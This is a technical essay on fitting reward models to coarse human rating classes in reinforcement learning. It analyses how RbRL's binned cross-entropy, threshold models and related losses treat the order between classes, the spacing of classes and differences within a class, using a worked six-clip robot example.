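# Learning reward functions from coarse human ratings: what different losses keep and discard

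## What does a rating class tell a reward model?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, or a clip when a person watches it as one piece of behaviour. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

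$$G(\tau) = r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2,a_2) + \gamma^2 r(s_3,a_3) + \dots$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 2.71. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, the average over all the trajectories its policy might produce.

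The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, the discount factor and a reward function. ("Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.) For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a Markov decision process without the reward function and adds a number $n$ of rating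 classes that a person can assign to a trajectory, numbered from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best).

Engineers first fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each state and action a number, to the human judgments. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the predicted return, the sum of the reward model's numbers. A person could in principle give the rewards directly, but Christiano and colleagues estimated that such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their reward model generalised from judgments on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The two steps can happen once each, on a fixed set of clips, or they can alternate. In their system, both steps ran at the same time. The policy produced new clips, people judged some of them, and these judgments updated the reward model while the policy was still training.

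In every method, people judge whole clips, but the reward model assigns a number to each step. A judgment therefore constrains only the sum of those numbers over the clip.

### Returns, preferences and ratings

The example used throughout is an invented set of six clips of a robot trying to walk. The returns in the table follow from what the rater cares about, but the training algorithm receives only the ratings.

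| Hidden return | What the robot does | Rating | Class number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | falls and breaks | bad | 0 |
| 2 | stands still | bad | 0 |
| 4 | walks poorly | okay | 1 |
| 5 | walks slightly better | okay | 1 |
| 8 | walks well | good | 2 |
| 10 | walks very well | good | 2 |

Suppose first that the rater could report the exact returns in the left-hand column. Even this supervision, the richest kind, does not determine the reward of every step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which reward functions no algorithm can tell apart, even with unlimited data, because they would produce exactly the same data. Exact returns of full trajectories leave two things undetermined. Reward can move between earlier and later steps in a way that leaves every total unchanged, and transitions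 that the agent can never reach can have any reward. Neither changes which policy is best in that environment. The data determine everything else, including the 42-point difference between the broken robot and the idle one.

With preferences, the rater watches two clips and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains. A single preference doesn't show how much better the chosen clip is, since the rater gives the same answer whether the returns are 10 and 8 or 2 and −40. Many noisy preferences can show this if the rater errs more often when the returns are close, because the error rate then depends on the difference between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that under one standard noise model (a logistic curve in the difference of the returns), noisy comparisons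 pin down the reward more tightly than error-free ones, which yield only the order.

It's worth putting the six clips through that noise model, because the result is less useful than it sounds. At a noise setting of 1, the rater prefers the 5 clip to the 4 clip about 73% of the time and the 10 clip to the 8 clip about 88% of the time. Those are measurable frequencies. The rater would prefer the broken robot to the idle one less than once in a quintillion comparisons. And Christiano and colleagues assumed in practice that people answer at random 10% of the time, which puts a floor of 5% under the error rate however large the gap is. Without clips of intermediate quality, no feasible number of comparisons would distinguish a gap of 42 from a gap of 30. (Skalse's group also stress that their result depends on the exact form of the noise.)

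A rating is a judgment of one clip on its own, so a rater can call two clips bad. Someone who must instead choose the better of two clips that score −40 and 2 can only answer that standing still is better, which looks the same as praise. Allowing ties doesn't fix this. Christiano's raters could mark two clips as equally good, but two equally dreadful clips are then recorded in the same way as two equally excellent ones. White and colleagues point out that two ratings of "good" imply a near tie, while a tie does not imply "good". Strict preferences also waste some of the rater's attention, because pairs too similar to compare drop out of the data.

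Within a class, ratings lose information that preferences keep. A rater who calls both the 8 clip and the 10 clip "good" hasn't reported which is better, as a rater comparing them could. White and colleagues concede that their method learns a less refined reward function than preferences do for this reason, and they suggest using ratings for a fast first pass and preferences to refine it. Which form of feedback is more informative therefore depends on which clips the rater sees.

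Graded preferences fall between binary preferences and ratings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), annotators mark one of a language model's answers as, say, "significantly better" or "slightly better" than another. These labels roughly indicate the size of the difference but don't rate either answer on its own. Ratings are also used with language models. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions to a chatbot's responses into four ordered classes, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and its reward model scores a response instead of a state and action.

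### How much information a rating can carry

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) defines one bit as the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Each doubling of the alternatives adds a bit. A strict preference therefore carries at most one bit, while a rating among $n$ classes carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 1.58 for three, 2.32 for five and 3 for eight.

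These are maxima, which ratings reach only if all classes are equally frequent, and real ratings can fall well short. Early in training most clips are bad. If a rater calls 80% of them "bad" and splits the rest evenly between "okay" and "good", the average rating carries 0.92 bits, slightly less than a well-chosen preference. These maxima also understate preferences a little, because letting raters declare a tie gives a preference three outcomes and the same 1.58-bit maximum as a three-class rating. However, a preference requires two clips and a rating only one, and people in White's user study gave ratings faster.

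Adding classes increases the information in a rating only up to a point, because raters can distinguish only so many levels. Miller collected experiments in which people identified single stimuli that varied in one respect. Listeners almost never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. Across pitch, loudness, saltiness, the size of squares and other such qualities, people transmitted 2.6 bits on average, equivalent to about 6.5 categories told apart without error. I would treat 6.5 as only a rough guide, because judging how well a robot walks is a different task from naming a tone, and stimuli that varied in several respects gave higher figures. Still, it suggests that a rating on a twenty-class scale will carry less than the maximum of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits.

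The number of bits also does not depend on what the bits describe. Distinguishing 5 from 8 takes as many bits as distinguishing −40 from 2, though a person who has to pay for the robot would not value the two distinctions equally.

### Order without distance

The labels rank "good" above "okay" and "okay" above "bad", but they don't specify the distances between them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the usual terms for this difference, ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences also have meaning. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit, because the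 conversion only multiplies by a constant and adds another.

The rating classes "bad", "okay" and "good" are numbered 0, 1 and 2, but the even spacing is arbitrary. Numbering them 0, 1 and 100 would describe the same ratings but could change their averages. Under the first numbering, one "bad" and one "good" average 1, the same as two ratings of "okay". Under the second, they average 50, while two ratings of "okay" still average 1. Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the true intervals are unequal. This matters for reward learning because expected return is a mean.

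Stevens granted that the "illegal" use of means on ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and he saw little use in outlawing it. Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting to the use of his categories as a guide to which analyses are allowed. Even if they are right, a reinforcement learning agent needs numbers with distances between them, and the ratings contain no distances. If the trained reward model places "good" twice as far above "bad" as "okay" is, that distance came from the loss, an assumption about how raters err, or the way the network generalises.

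### Three things a loss can keep or discard

A loss function measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Different losses lead the model to fit the same six ratings in different ways, and it helps to distinguish three properties of the result.

The ratings do contain the order between classes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) turns this order into a precise condition: whenever one trajectory has a lower rating class than another, its predicted return must also be lower. In the example, this determines the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of clips. The true returns satisfy the condition, as do the predicted returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (in table order). The predictions 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 also satisfy it, although they rank the broken robot above the idle one. If every clip so far is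 rated "bad", any reward model satisfies the condition, so being able to call both clips bad gives no advantage until a clip from another class is added.

Class spacing is the distance between the returns a trained reward model predicts for successive rating classes. The hidden returns of the three classes average −19, 4.5 and 9, so the true spacings are 23.5 and 4.5. A model that predicts 0, 1 and 2 gets the order right but makes the spacings equal. The average of −19 describes the "bad" class poorly, because no clip in that class has a return near it.

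Ratings omit within-class differences, the differences in quality or in kind between trajectories with the same rating. These amount to 1 point among the "okay" clips and 2 among the "good" ones, which few people would miss. Among the "bad" clips they amount to 42 points, out of a range of 50 for all six clips, so the ratings omit most of the information about this set. This happens even though the rater correctly rated every "bad" clip below every "okay" clip.

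A loss can discard a difference between clips in two ways. It can push the model towards a particular prediction, such as equal returns for all clips in a class, or it can leave the difference unconstrained. In the second case, the reward model may still get the difference right if it learns from other clips that falling goes with low ratings, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

The main losses for ratings are these:

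- Cross-entropy over return bins, the loss in White's rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), divides the scale of predicted returns into one bin per class and penalises the model when a clip's predicted return makes its actual rating improbable.
- A threshold model assumes that the rater perceives a hidden score with some random error and reports the class into which it falls, and it learns the cut points between classes along with the score.
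- Regression on class numbers treats 0, 1 and 2 as measurements and trains the model to predict them, an option that *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) takes up because cross-entropy, on its account, ignores the order of the classes.
- Losses on pairs and lists first convert the ratings into comparisons, such as "this good clip beats that okay clip", and train the model to reproduce them.
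- Regression on soft ranks, the method that Kharyal and colleagues call R4, takes one clip from each class, sorts them by predicted return with a smooth approximation of sorting, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's approximate rank and its class number.

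## What does cross-entropy over return bins teach the model?

In RbRL, White and colleagues treat reward learning as classification, with a clip as the input and its rating as the class to predict. Most classifiers can use any information in their input, but RbRL uses only the clip's predicted return, a single number. This restriction largely explains how RbRL affects order, class spacing and within-class differences.

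### From a predicted return to a loss

Suppose the reward model has already learned the hidden returns of the six clips exactly, so its predicted returns are −40, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. RbRL first rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a step known as min-max normalisation:

$$x(\tau) = \frac{\hat G(\tau) - \min \hat G}{\max \hat G - \min \hat G}$$

Here $\hat G(\tau)$ is the clip's predicted return, and the minimum and maximum run over all rated clips. The broken robot gets 0, the robot that walks very well gets 1, and the four clips in between get 0.84, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.96.

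RbRL then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one bin per rating class. The outer boundaries are $B_0 = 0$ and $B_n = 1$. To place the others, the algorithm sorts the clips by $x$ and cuts the list so that each bin holds as many clips as the rater put in that class. Each cut lies halfway between the clips on either side. Our rater put two clips in each class, which gives $B_1 = 0.86$ and $B_2 = 0.93$, so "bad" takes up 86% of the interval and the other two classes 7% each. The algorithm recomputes the boundaries as training changes the predictions.

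White and colleagues chose this rule because people use the classes in very different proportions. It guarantees that each bin contains the right number of clips, though not the right ones. If the reward model swapped the predictions of an "okay" clip and a "good" one, they would land in each other's bins and the boundaries would stay where they were. Kharyal and colleagues list the boundaries among the things that a user of RbRL has to specify, but in White's version they follow from the ratings and the predictions. What the user does have to choose is $k$, which appears in the probability that a clip at $x$ receives rating $i$:

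$$Q_i(x) = \frac{e^{-k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(x-B_j)(x-B_{j+1})}}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponent for class $i$ is positive when $x$ lies inside bin $i$ and zero or negative when it lies outside, so the most probable rating is the one whose bin contains $x$.

RbRL minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the sum of $-\ln Q_c$ over all clips, where $c$ is the rating the person gave each clip. With $k = 30$, the idle robot at 0.84 has a probability of 0.51 of being rated "bad", 0.29 of "okay" and 0.20 of "good". The person rated it "bad", so its loss is $-\ln 0.51 = 0.68$. The loss would be 0 for a certain and correct prediction and 1.10 for an even guess among the three classes.

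### The square cancels

The formula for $Q_i$ looks like a bell curve over each bin, since the exponent contains $-kx^2$. That appearance is misleading. The following simplification doesn't come from a paper, but it takes only a little algebra. Multiplying out the exponent gives

$$-k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1}) = -kx^2 + k(B_i+B_{i+1})\,x - kB_iB_{i+1}$$

The term $-kx^2$ is the same for every class. It therefore multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor, and cancels. What is left in the exponent is a straight line in $x$ for each class, with a steeper slope for higher classes. Subtracting the line for one class from the line for the next gives

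$$\ln\frac{Q_{i+1}(x)}{Q_i(x)} = k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})$$

This is an adjacent-category logit model, in which the log-odds between two neighbouring classes rise linearly with the score. The two classes are equally likely at the boundary $B_{i+1}$. How fast the odds change on either side depends on $k$ and the combined width of the two bins.

The exponent also equals $-k(x-M_i)^2 + kw_i^2/4$, where $M_i$ is the midpoint of bin $i$ and $w_i$ is its width. When all bins are equally wide, the second term cancels, and a class's probability depends only on how far the clip is from each midpoint. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) uses only the squared-distance term. Its formula matches the original for equal bins, but for unequal bins it makes neighbouring classes tie halfway between their midpoints instead of at their boundary.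 In the example, the tie between "bad" and "okay" would move from 0.86 to 0.66, so "okay" would be the most probable class for the idle robot at 0.84, which lies in the "bad" bin.

### Where the loss moves each class

White and colleagues state that $Q_i$ is highest when a clip lies exactly in the middle of bin $i$ and falls steadily on both sides. Kharyal and colleagues repeat this claim and argue from it that RbRL draws all clips in a class towards the midpoint of their bin and so suppresses differences within the class.

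The midpoint does maximise the numerator of $Q_i$. But the denominator also changes with $x$, and the two have to be considered together. Differentiating the loss of a clip with rating $c$, while holding the boundaries fixed, gives

$$\frac{d(-\ln Q_c)}{dx} = 2k\left(\sum_j Q_j M_j - M_c\right)$$

The sum is the average of the midpoints, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns. (This, too, is a calculation from the formula and not a published result, although Kharyal and colleagues give an equivalent derivative and base their conclusion on it.) Training lowers a clip's predicted return when this average is above the midpoint of the clip's own class and raises it when the average is below.

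The average of the class midpoints, weighted by the model's probabilities, is always above the lowest class's midpoint, because the model always gives the higher classes some probability. So training pushes the predicted returns of "bad" clips all the way to 0 and, by the same reasoning, those of "good" clips to 1.

White and colleagues illustrate the formula with five classes, $k = 30$ and boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With those settings, the midpoint claim fails for the lowest class, whose probability is 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1 but 0.92 at 0. The claim holds for the middle class, whose probability reaches its maximum of 0.62 at $x = 0.5$ because the neighbours on both sides balance. The probability of the second-lowest class peaks at $x = 0.298$, very close to its midpoint of 0.3.

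Kharyal and colleagues also claim in their proof that the loss is minimized when a clip lies at either boundary of its bin or at the midpoint. A boundary can't be a minimum for the middle class in this example, because at $x = 0.4$ the middle class and the one below it each have a probability of 0.46, well below 0.62.

Their criticism of RbRL still holds after the correction. With fixed boundaries, every clip in a class has the same loss curve, which has a single lowest point between 0 and 1. A reward model flexible enough to place each clip freely would therefore give all clips in the class the same predicted return. This means RbRL pushes within-class differences towards zero rather than leaving them unconstrained. The push is weak in the middle of the range, where moving a middle-class clip from 0.45 to 0.5 raises the probability of its class only from 0.57 to 0.62. A real network can't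 adjust each clip independently, so it will often leave some differences.

### The spacing comes from the loss

If each class collapses to a point, the distances between those points are the class spacing. With three classes, we can work out where the points end up. This derivation doesn't come from a paper either.

Normalisation puts the "bad" clips at 0 and the "good" clips at 1. Let the "okay" clips be at $m$, somewhere between. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring groups, so $B_1 = m/2$ and $B_2 = (1+m)/2$. Since the outer groups are already at the ends of the scale, only the loss on the "okay" clips can change $m$. The derivative above has two parts for such a clip. The probability that the model wrongly gives to "bad" pushes the clip up with strength $kQ_0(1+m)/2$, and the probability that it wrongly gives to "good" pushes it down with strength $kQ_2(2-m)/2$. After inserting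 the formulas for $Q_0$ and $Q_2$, the logarithm of the ratio between the upward and the downward push comes to

$$\ln\frac{1+m}{2-m} + k\left(\tfrac12 - m\right)$$

This is zero at $m = 1/2$, so the pushes balance there. The second term is positive below 1/2, which moves the clips up, and negative above 1/2, which moves them down. The first term has the opposite effect but is too small to matter once $k$ exceeds about 1.4. So for any larger $k$, the "okay" class settles halfway between "bad" and "good".

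This calculation doesn't use the true returns. In the example, the average hidden returns of the three classes would put "okay" at 0.84. With $k = 30$, an "okay" clip has a loss of 0.22 there and only 0.007 at 1/2, so training moves it to 1/2. Normalisation only shifts and stretches the predicted returns, so even spacing on the normalised scale means even spacing in the rewards that the agent later maximises.

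With more classes, the learned spacing is slightly uneven but still doesn't depend on the true spacing. For four classes and $k = 30$, the same balance of pushes gives gaps of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The outer gaps are a little wider because the outermost bins stop at 0 and 1.

The same tendencies appear in the six clips. The table gives the average loss per clip for five possible reward models, with $k = 30$ and the boundaries computed separately for each model.

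| Predicted returns (worst clip to best) | Order between classes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| −40, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 (the hidden returns) | correct | 0.59 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | correct | 0.08 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 | correct | 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | correct | 0.005 |
| 0, 0, 50, 76, 74, 100 | one pair wrong | 0.27 |

The hidden returns have the highest loss, although they put every clip in the right bin. The model that gives every clip in a class the same return and spaces the classes evenly has the lowest. The second and third models have exactly the same loss because swapping two clips with the same rating doesn't change the sum.

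The last row is more surprising because RbRL scores that model better than the true returns, even though the model ranks a clip rated "okay" above a clip rated "good". The mistake adds little to the loss because the two clips lie just either side of a boundary. The true returns score worse because they crowd four clips from three different classes, and a fifth at the top, into the upper sixth of the scale. So even with perfectly consistent ratings, a model's RbRL loss doesn't prove whether it orders the clips correctly. The table also confirms a proposition of Kharyal and colleagues, that the person's true reward function doesn't necessarily minimise the RbRL loss. Their argument relied on the midpoint claim, but the conclusion holds without it.

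### Does the loss ignore how wrong a prediction is?

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so the loss doesn't reflect that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1.

The objection is correct for an ordinary classifier. It computes a separate score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a clip is rated "good" and the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.1. The loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ whether the remaining 0.9 goes to "okay" or to "bad". Reordering the classes would also leave the loss unchanged.

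RbRL also uses a softmax, but it computes every class score from the single number $x$. A clip with a high probability of "bad" must have a low $x$, which makes "good" less likely than "okay". The penalty therefore depends on how far the prediction is from the rating. For a clip rated "very good" on the five-class scale, with even bins and $k = 30$, the loss is about 1.7 if the reward model predicts 0.7, one bin too low, and about 19.5 if it predicts 0.1, in the lowest bin.

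Between those points the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. For equal bins it equals $k(x-M_c)^2$ plus a term that stays between 0.27 and 0.48 at the five midpoints, so most of the loss is a squared error between the prediction and the midpoint of the correct bin. RbRL with these settings therefore takes the distance between classes into account and is close to a regression on evenly spaced targets. The extra term has a large effect only near the two ends, where it moves the outer targets to 0 and 1.

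Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately give up much of this sensitivity in a later variant of RbRL, described in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their ratings come from an AI model that interprets images and text instead of from a person. Because this model sometimes gives wrong ratings, they replace the cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which earlier theoretical work had found more robust to wrong labels. They compute the error on probabilities, not class numbers, by adding up the gaps between each $Q_i$ and its ideal value (1 for the actual rating, 0 for the rest). The sum equals $2(1-Q_c)$, so it never exceeds 2.

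The next table shows how the losses respond to the misplaced "very good" clip. It keeps the five even bins throughout.

| Predicted position $x$ | Cross-entropy, $k = 30$ | Cross-entropy, $k = 1$ | Mean absolute error, $k = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct bin) | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 5.28 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| 0.3 | 11.28 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 19.47 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

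With $k = 30$, the mean absolute error is nearly flat from 0.5 downwards. A clip that the model has badly misplaced therefore gets almost no correction, which is helpful if the rating was a mistake but otherwise leaves the reward model's error in place. Luu and colleagues write the probability formula without $k$, which amounts to setting $k = 1$. The probabilities then never come close to zero, so the correction doesn't vanish.

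### What k controls

White and colleagues describe $k$ as a measure of how noisy the rater's labels are. Choosing a large $k$ means assuming that the rater is consistent, because a small movement of $x$ across a boundary then changes the odds sharply. In the table's first column of losses, if the clip at 0.1 really was terrible and the rater pressed the wrong button, that one mistake adds 19.5 to the loss, as much as about 70 correctly placed clips at 0.27 each. With $k = 1$, the same mistake adds 2.0, compared with 1.4 for a clip in the correct bin.

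In many models of human choice, a noise setting of this kind hardly matters, because the reward model can compensate by scaling up its rewards. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the noise. Normalisation prevents this because $x$ runs from 0 to 1 however large the predicted returns are, so $k$ alone limits how confident the model can become. With five even bins and $k = 1$, the highest probability the model can give "very bad" is 0.26, not much higher than the 0.20 of a random guess.

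The right value of $k$ also depends on the number of classes, because more classes mean narrower bins. If the bins are equally wide, the weight of a neighbouring class relative to the correct one is $e^{-k/n^2}$ in the middle of a bin. With $k = 30$, that is 0.04 for three classes, 0.30 for five and 0.74 for ten. Moving from five classes to ten without changing $k$ therefore also models the rater as much less reliable. Keeping the ratio constant would require a $k$ four times as large.

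Published values of $k$ differ widely. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* sets $k$ to 30 in its experiments, the same value White and colleagues use in their illustration. Luu and colleagues' formula implies a $k$ of 1. Rose and colleagues, who call $k$ a confidence index, consider values from 0.1 to 10 and advise staying near 1.

That advice fits poorly with the spacing calculation. With three classes and $k$ below 4/3, the first term in the balance of pushes outweighs the second, and the "okay" class drifts towards whichever end it is already nearer instead of settling at 1/2. Similarly, with five classes, even bins and $k$ below about 3.5, the loss for a clip rated "bad" is lowest at 0, the same place as for "very bad", and the loss for "good" is lowest at 1, along with "very good". Only the middle class keeps its own target, so the five ratings share three targets. These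 results assume a reward model that can move every clip freely, and a network that has to generalise across clips may never get near them. But at such low values of $k$, the loss does little to keep neighbouring classes apart, and any spacing that appears will come more from the network than from the ratings.

### One extreme clip changes the scale for all the others

Normalisation uses the lowest and highest predicted returns, so a single extreme prediction sets the scale, as the broken robot's does among the six clips. Without the broken robot, the predicted returns run from 2 to 10. The clip of the robot walking well lies at 0.75, and with $k = 30$ the model assigns it a probability of "good" 137 times that of "okay". With the broken robot included, the same clip moves to 0.96 and its odds of "good" over "okay" fall to 1.13 to 1, although neither its predicted return nor the boundary between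 the two classes has changed in the original units.

The effect is so large because the log-odds contain the product of two lengths, the combined width of the bins and the distance from the boundary. The broken robot widens the range from 8 to 50, a factor of 6.25. Both lengths shrink by that factor, so the log-odds shrink by its square, about 39. For the clips at the upper end, adding one outlier has the same effect as lowering $k$ from 30 to less than 1.

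Training then pushes the model to close the gap between the outlier and the rest of its class. If the model starts from the true returns, the strongest push on any of the six clips lowers the idle robot's predicted return towards the broken robot's. This push is almost three times as strong as the next strongest. Closing the gap is useful when an extreme prediction is just an untrained network's error, but here the 42-point gap was real.

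White's version takes the minimum and maximum from the whole set of rated clips. Luu and colleagues compute them, and the boundaries, separately for each training batch, the small sample of clips that the algorithm uses for one update. A clip's position therefore depends on which other clips are in the batch. For example, "walks well" is at 0.96 in a batch that includes the broken robot, but at 0.75 in a batch of only the other five clips.

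Batches that contain only one class cause a worse problem, and they are common early in training, when nearly all ratings are "bad". Normalisation spreads the "bad" clips over the entire interval, however similar they are, and the batch has no other ratings to help place the boundaries. Luu and colleagues found that the reward model then tended to predict the dominant class for every clip. They changed the sampling so that every batch includes clips from all classes, and gave rare classes more weight in the loss.

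Normalisation also discards the overall level of the returns. Adding 100 to every predicted return, or doubling all of them, leaves every $x$ and therefore the loss unchanged. RbRL thus retains the absolute judgment in a rating of "bad" only as a position relative to the other rated clips. In White's experiments every clip had 50 steps, so adding 2 to the reward of each step would raise every undiscounted return by 100 without changing the loss. This is harmless in a task where episodes always have the same length. But if an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls over, a constant bonus per step favours staying alive and a constant penalty favours ending the episode quickly, even though the RbRL loss is the same for both.

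## What do threshold models and regression on class numbers assume about the gaps?

RbRL tends to space the classes evenly because of its loss, not because of the ratings. A threshold model can learn uneven spacing, but only if raters sometimes confuse neighbouring classes. Regression on class numbers fixes the spacing before training starts.

### A hidden score with learned cut points

A threshold model learns each clip's hidden score together with the cut points $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_{n-2}$ that separate the classes. In the most common version, the rater's error in perceiving the score follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The probability that a clip with score $s$ receives class $j$ or lower is then

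$$P(\text{rating} \le j) = \sigma(b_j - s), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Peter McCullagh presented this model in 1980 under the name proportional odds. For ratings of clips, the score is the predicted return, and raising it by 1 multiplies the odds of a rating above each cut point by the same factor, $e \approx 2.72$. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives the ordered probit model. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) computes the score with a neural network, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies the same cut points to graded comparisons.

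Suppose the reward model has learned the hidden returns of the six clips and the cut points lie halfway between neighbouring classes, at 3 and 6.5. The robot that walks slightly better has a score of 5, so the probability of "bad" is $\sigma(3-5) = 0.12$ and the probability of "okay" or lower is $\sigma(6.5-5) = 0.82$. Subtracting gives 0.70 for "okay", which leaves 0.18 for "good". The rater chose "okay", so the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$.

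| Score | Rating | P(bad) | P(okay) | P(good) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | bad | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | bad | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 4 | okay | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 5 | okay | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 8 | good | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 10 | good | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In RbRL, the broken robot's extreme return squeezed the other five clips into the top of the scale. A threshold model doesn't normalise the returns, so one outlier has no effect on the probabilities of the other clips. Training also barely changes the broken robot's return, because lowering it could hardly make "bad" more probable. It does push the idle robot's return down, but more weakly as that return moves away from the cut point. Differences within the outermost classes are therefore largely unconstrained. In a middle class, the model behaves more like RbRL and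 pulls all the returns towards the midpoint between the two cut points (4.75 for "okay").

One wrong button press also distorts the reward model less than in RbRL, because far from the correct class the loss grows in proportion to the distance rather than its square.

### The same model as a series of yes-or-no questions

Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, replace the single rating with $n-1$ questions of the form "is this above class $j$?". A clip rated "okay" is above "bad" but not above "okay", so its answers are yes and no. An earlier network for estimating ages from photographs gave each question its own weights, and its answers could contradict each other, for example by making a person older than 30 but younger than 20. The method of Cao and colleagues, CORAL, uses one shared score for all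 the questions and a separate constant for each:

$$P(\text{rating} > j) = \sigma(s - b_j)$$

This is the proportional-odds formula turned round. The loss differs slightly, however, because CORAL adds up the cross-entropies of the separate questions. For the clip with a score of 5, the two questions cost 0.13 and 0.20, a total of 0.33 instead of 0.36. The reason for the difference is an identity that takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't come from the paper:

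$$\sigma(b_1-s) - \sigma(b_0-s) = \sigma(b_1-s)\,\sigma(s-b_0)\,\bigl(1-e^{-(b_1-b_0)}\bigr)$$

The left side is the probability of "okay" in the proportional-odds model. CORAL's loss uses only the first two factors on the right. The third doesn't contain the clip's score, so both losses push the score of an "okay" clip in the same direction with the same strength. The losses differ more for misplaced clips in the outer classes. If the model gives a score of 10 to a clip rated "bad", the proportional-odds loss is 7.0, but CORAL's is 10.5 because it adds up the errors on both questions.

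The third factor also keeps the cut points apart, because it falls to zero when they meet. CORAL has no such term, but Cao and colleagues proved that its cut points still come out in the right order. If two of them were reversed, setting one equal to the other would always lower the loss. Neither loss requires information about how far apart the classes should be.

### Raters' confusions set the gaps

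The distances have to come from somewhere, and in a threshold model they come from inconsistent ratings. Suppose that raters judge many clips of three kinds and that their answers divide as follows. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation below applies the formula directly.)

| Kind of clip | bad | okay | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands still | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| walks poorly | 10% | 60% | 30% |
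| walks well | 1% | 19% | 80% |

The log-odds of a rating above "bad" equal $s - b_0$. They are $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ for standing still and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ for walking poorly. Subtracting them cancels the cut point $b_0$, so the two scores are 4.4 apart. The log-odds of a rating above "okay" are −0.85 for walking poorly and 1.39 for walking well, so those scores are 2.2 apart. The model therefore makes the lower gap about twice as large as the upper one, although no rater reported a distance.

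*Measuring Wikipedia Article Quality in One Dimension by Extending ORES* (2021) fits a threshold model to Wikipedia's quality classes, with predictions from the automatic classifier ORES as inputs, to measure how far apart the classes are.

These distances are measured in units of the rater's error. A score difference of 1.8 is one standard deviation of the logistic distribution. If raters became twice as erratic while the clips stayed the same, every learned distance would halve, but the best policy would stay the same. The model also assumes that the error is equally large along the whole scale. If raters are less consistent about bad walking than about good walking, only the lower distances shrink, and this can change the trained policy.

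The assumed error distribution also affects the estimated gaps, most of all when confusions are rare. Suppose raters place one clip above a cut point 99% of the time and another 90% of the time. The first clip is 2.09 times as far from the cut point as the second if errors are logistic, but 1.82 times as far if they are normal. Twenty ratings are too few to distinguish 99% from 97%, so the data will seldom show which distribution is right.

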